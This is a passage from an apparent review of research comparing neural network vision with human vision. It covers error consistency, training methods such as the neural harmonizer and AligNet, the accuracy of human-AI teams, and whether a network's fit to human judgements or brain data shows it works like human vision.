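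Current models are also far from the limit. Wolff and colleagues trained a filter to raise OpenCLIP's κ, using the benchmark's own images and human answers, and reached only 0.38 at 73% accuracy, hardly better than with simple blurring. A much higher κ is mathematically possible at that accuracy. Existing models could therefore become both more accurate and more human-like, though beyond some point improving one would worsen the other.

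### Human-like structure as a way to better tools

Some researchers report training methods that already improve both. They reason that people group objects in ways that carry over to new situations, so a network with similar groupings should cope better with unfamiliar images. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but may miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common. Ying and colleagues argue that people should also find a human-like system easier to anticipate and less tiring to work with, because they predict what a partner will do partly by simulating how the partner thinks.

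Fel and colleagues trained networks to use the same parts of a picture as people. They first compared 84 networks with the human maps from the ClickMe game. On a scale where 100% is the agreement between two halves of the players, the highest score was 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network on ImageNet at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy.

Their method, called the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the usual training objective:

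$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i}\left\| z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \right\| + \lambda_2 \sum_k \theta_k^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, $g$ is the map of pixels that most affect the network's answer, and $\phi$ is the map of regions that people marked as important. $P_i$ produces versions of each map from fine to coarse, $z$ puts the two maps on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only regions of above-average importance. The last term keeps the network's settings $\theta_k$ small. Training therefore rewards a network for labelling images correctly and for relying on the regions that people marked.

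After this training, a vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its top-1 accuracy improved by 4%. A ResNet-50 and a VGG16 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet's match with people improved a lot, but its accuracy rose only slightly.

The method trains networks on the same kind of map that the test uses, so the large rise in the match is less surprising than it looks. People also tend to mark the middle of a picture. The average of all the human maps, used as one fixed map for every picture, matched people better than half of the 84 networks did. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning where people usually click.

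A second experiment is more convincing because the networks had not been trained on it. Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal. The pictures showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players of a similar game had marked as important. As more of these pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. Fel and colleagues compared the shapes of these accuracy curves, so the result does not show that people and the network failed on the same pictures.

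Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to change how networks group objects. They used THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. THINGS covers only 1,854 images, and Lampinen and Greff explain that large networks trained directly on so few would memorise them and lose earlier skills. Muttenthaler's team therefore worked in three steps.

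1. They left a large network called SigLIP unchanged and trained a small addition on the human judgements. This raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where people's own consistency sets a ceiling of about 67%.
2. They used this "teacher" to judge ten million new sets of three ImageNet images. Each set had two images from one broad group and one from another. The resulting dataset is called AligNet.
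3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people to test these networks. The table shows how often the networks chose the same image as most people did.

| Images to compare | Networks before | Networks after | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
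| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across the boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad categories. The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the broad comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

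The networks also became more useful as tools. Their accuracy at learning a category from one example rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, the set of clear photographs that earlier models had misclassified.

These gains do not contradict the limit on κ, because neither method requires a network to give wrong answers. The odd-one-out task has no correct answer apart from what people say, so a network can match people on it without losing accuracy. The same is true of marking the regions that matter. Matching people's similarity judgements also does not mean matching their errors. A network may group lizards with other animals, as people do, yet fail on different lizard photographs from the ones people find hard. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came closest to people on silhouettes but did poorly on odd-one-out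 judgements.

It is also unclear how far human-like structure carries over to other tasks. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues asked 91 people to learn by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each pictured gift. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. Another 82 people learned which of two images carried the larger reward. The researchers then tested how well 86 networks predicted people's choices.

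The networks tested included some trained with the harmonizer and some trained with two methods based on similarity judgements, one of them a forerunner of AligNet. None of the three methods consistently improved the predictions, although the harmonizer and AligNet's forerunner made networks better at the tasks on average. Networks whose maps matched the ClickMe players more closely tended to predict these choices worse, with a correlation of −0.48. Networks that are more human-like in one respect can therefore be less so in another. AligNet itself was not tested and may do better.

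People's judgements of similarity also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When a picture of a deer was shown with them, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, whereas a model that ignored the deer chose the dog. Letting the context picture change the model's similarities improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, and it helped even the networks trained on AligNet. A network whose similarities between objects are fixed can match people only on average.

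A tool's agreement with people is only indirect evidence that users can predict its answers. A direct test would be to show users images, ask them what the tool will answer, and check whether they guess correctly more often for a human-like tool than for an ordinary one of the same accuracy.

### Different mistakes as an advantage in a team

When a person and a tool work together, similar mistakes can be a drawback, because nobody has a reason to check a wrong answer that both give. If their answers differ, at least one is wrong and someone can look again. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* applies the same reasoning to language models that judge other models' work.

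The share of images that both get wrong follows directly from κ. If their accuracies are $p$ and $q$ and their expected agreement is $c_{\text{exp}}$, this share is

$$w = (1-p)(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,(1 - c_{\text{exp}}).$$

Suppose a person and a tool are each right on 90% of images, and a perfect referee picks the right answer whenever either gives it. The team is right on 99% of images if κ is 0 and on 94.5% if κ is 0.5. If κ is 1, the team is right on 90%, so the tool adds nothing.

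Athreya and Malladi's silhouette results illustrate the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and the transformer ViT-B/16 had almost the same accuracy, but Claude had a much higher κ with people. By the formula, an average person and Claude both failed on about 17.5% of the silhouettes, compared with about 11% for a person and ViT-B/16. With a perfect referee, a person paired with ViT-B/16, the less human-like model, would therefore score six or seven percentage points higher than a person paired with Claude, though the exact difference is uncertain because the test was small.

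Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied human–AI teams in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. People and several networks classified the same noisy photographs, and a statistical model combined their answers, taking into account how confident each was. The combined answers could be more accurate than either the person's or the network's alone, even when one was clearly more accurate than the other, as long as the gap in accuracy stayed within a limit. The less correlated their confidence was, the larger that gap could be.

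That study used a formula to combine human and machine answers. When people have to decide for themselves whether to trust a machine, the results are often disappointing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was, which suggests that people often overruled correct advice or accepted wrong advice.

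Unusual mistakes are useful only if someone can recognise them. Any user can spot the error when a tool labels a teapot on a lawn as a golf ball. If the same tool makes an unusual error on an X-ray, a doctor may have no way to tell whether the tool is wrong or has detected something the doctor missed. This is a reason to prefer predictable tools. A good tool would fail on different images from those the user gets wrong, but in circumstances the user can learn to expect, such as poor light.

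### What a match with people would leave open

A researcher who finds that one network predicts human responses best may conclude that people represent images in a similar way. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this inference is reliable. They ran experiments on responses produced by a network, so they knew the right answer.

Avitan and Golan took 20 varied networks and 4.5 million odd-one-out judgements from THINGS. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, and researchers often reweight and mix these numbers to improve the fit to people. Avitan and Golan did this for every network and added enough randomness to make its answers as variable as human ones. They then used one network to generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 to those judgements from scratch, and checked which predicted new ones best. If the method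 works, it should be the network that generated the data.

With a few thousand judgements, the network that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The rate was below 50% with 100,000 judgements and still below 80% with 4.2 million. The mistakes were also systematic, since one version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other networks had produced. When the researchers added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off at about 70%.

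Much of the problem comes from the reweighting, which moves all the networks towards the same human-like arrangement of objects and hides their original differences. Without it, the networks were easier to tell apart but predicted people's responses much less well. A researcher who always prefers the better prediction will therefore tend to choose the method that is worse at identifying the right model. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images that make the networks disagree and limiting how far researchers may adjust a network to fit the data.

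AligNet's teacher is a reweighted network of this kind, fitted to the same collection of judgements. The teacher's close match with people is useful for training other networks, but it is weak evidence that SigLIP represented objects as people do. This problem affects error consistency less, because researchers usually calculate it from a network's own answers without fitting anything to people. Real experiments are also harder than these simulations because human vision is never among the candidates, so even a perfect method could find only the closest of several wrong models.

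In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from brain recordings. They compared 47 networks with the brain activity of ten people who watched over a thousand short videos. Very different networks matched the activity about equally well. With a fitted linear model, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

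The researchers then added a stricter requirement, that a network resembling one visual region of the brain should also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to the other regions. Each region has its own pattern, which is much the same from person to person. For example, a good model of V1, an early region that responds to simple features, should not be equally good at predicting later regions that respond to complex ones. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the best overall scores, failed this test for most regions, and no network matched the human patterns as closely as human brains match each other.

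Höfling and colleagues therefore propose separate criteria for tools and models. A network is good enough as a tool if it predicts brain activity well. A tool in this sense predicts people's responses, and it could do that well and still name objects poorly. To claim that the network computes what the brain computes, a researcher needs stronger evidence, such as the pattern across brain regions and experiments that test causes.

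Their evidence comes from brain scans, but the same idea could apply to behaviour. Without being refitted, a network that matches people on one set of photographs should also change its answers as people do when an experimenter shuffles the tiles of a picture, blurs it or shows it for longer.
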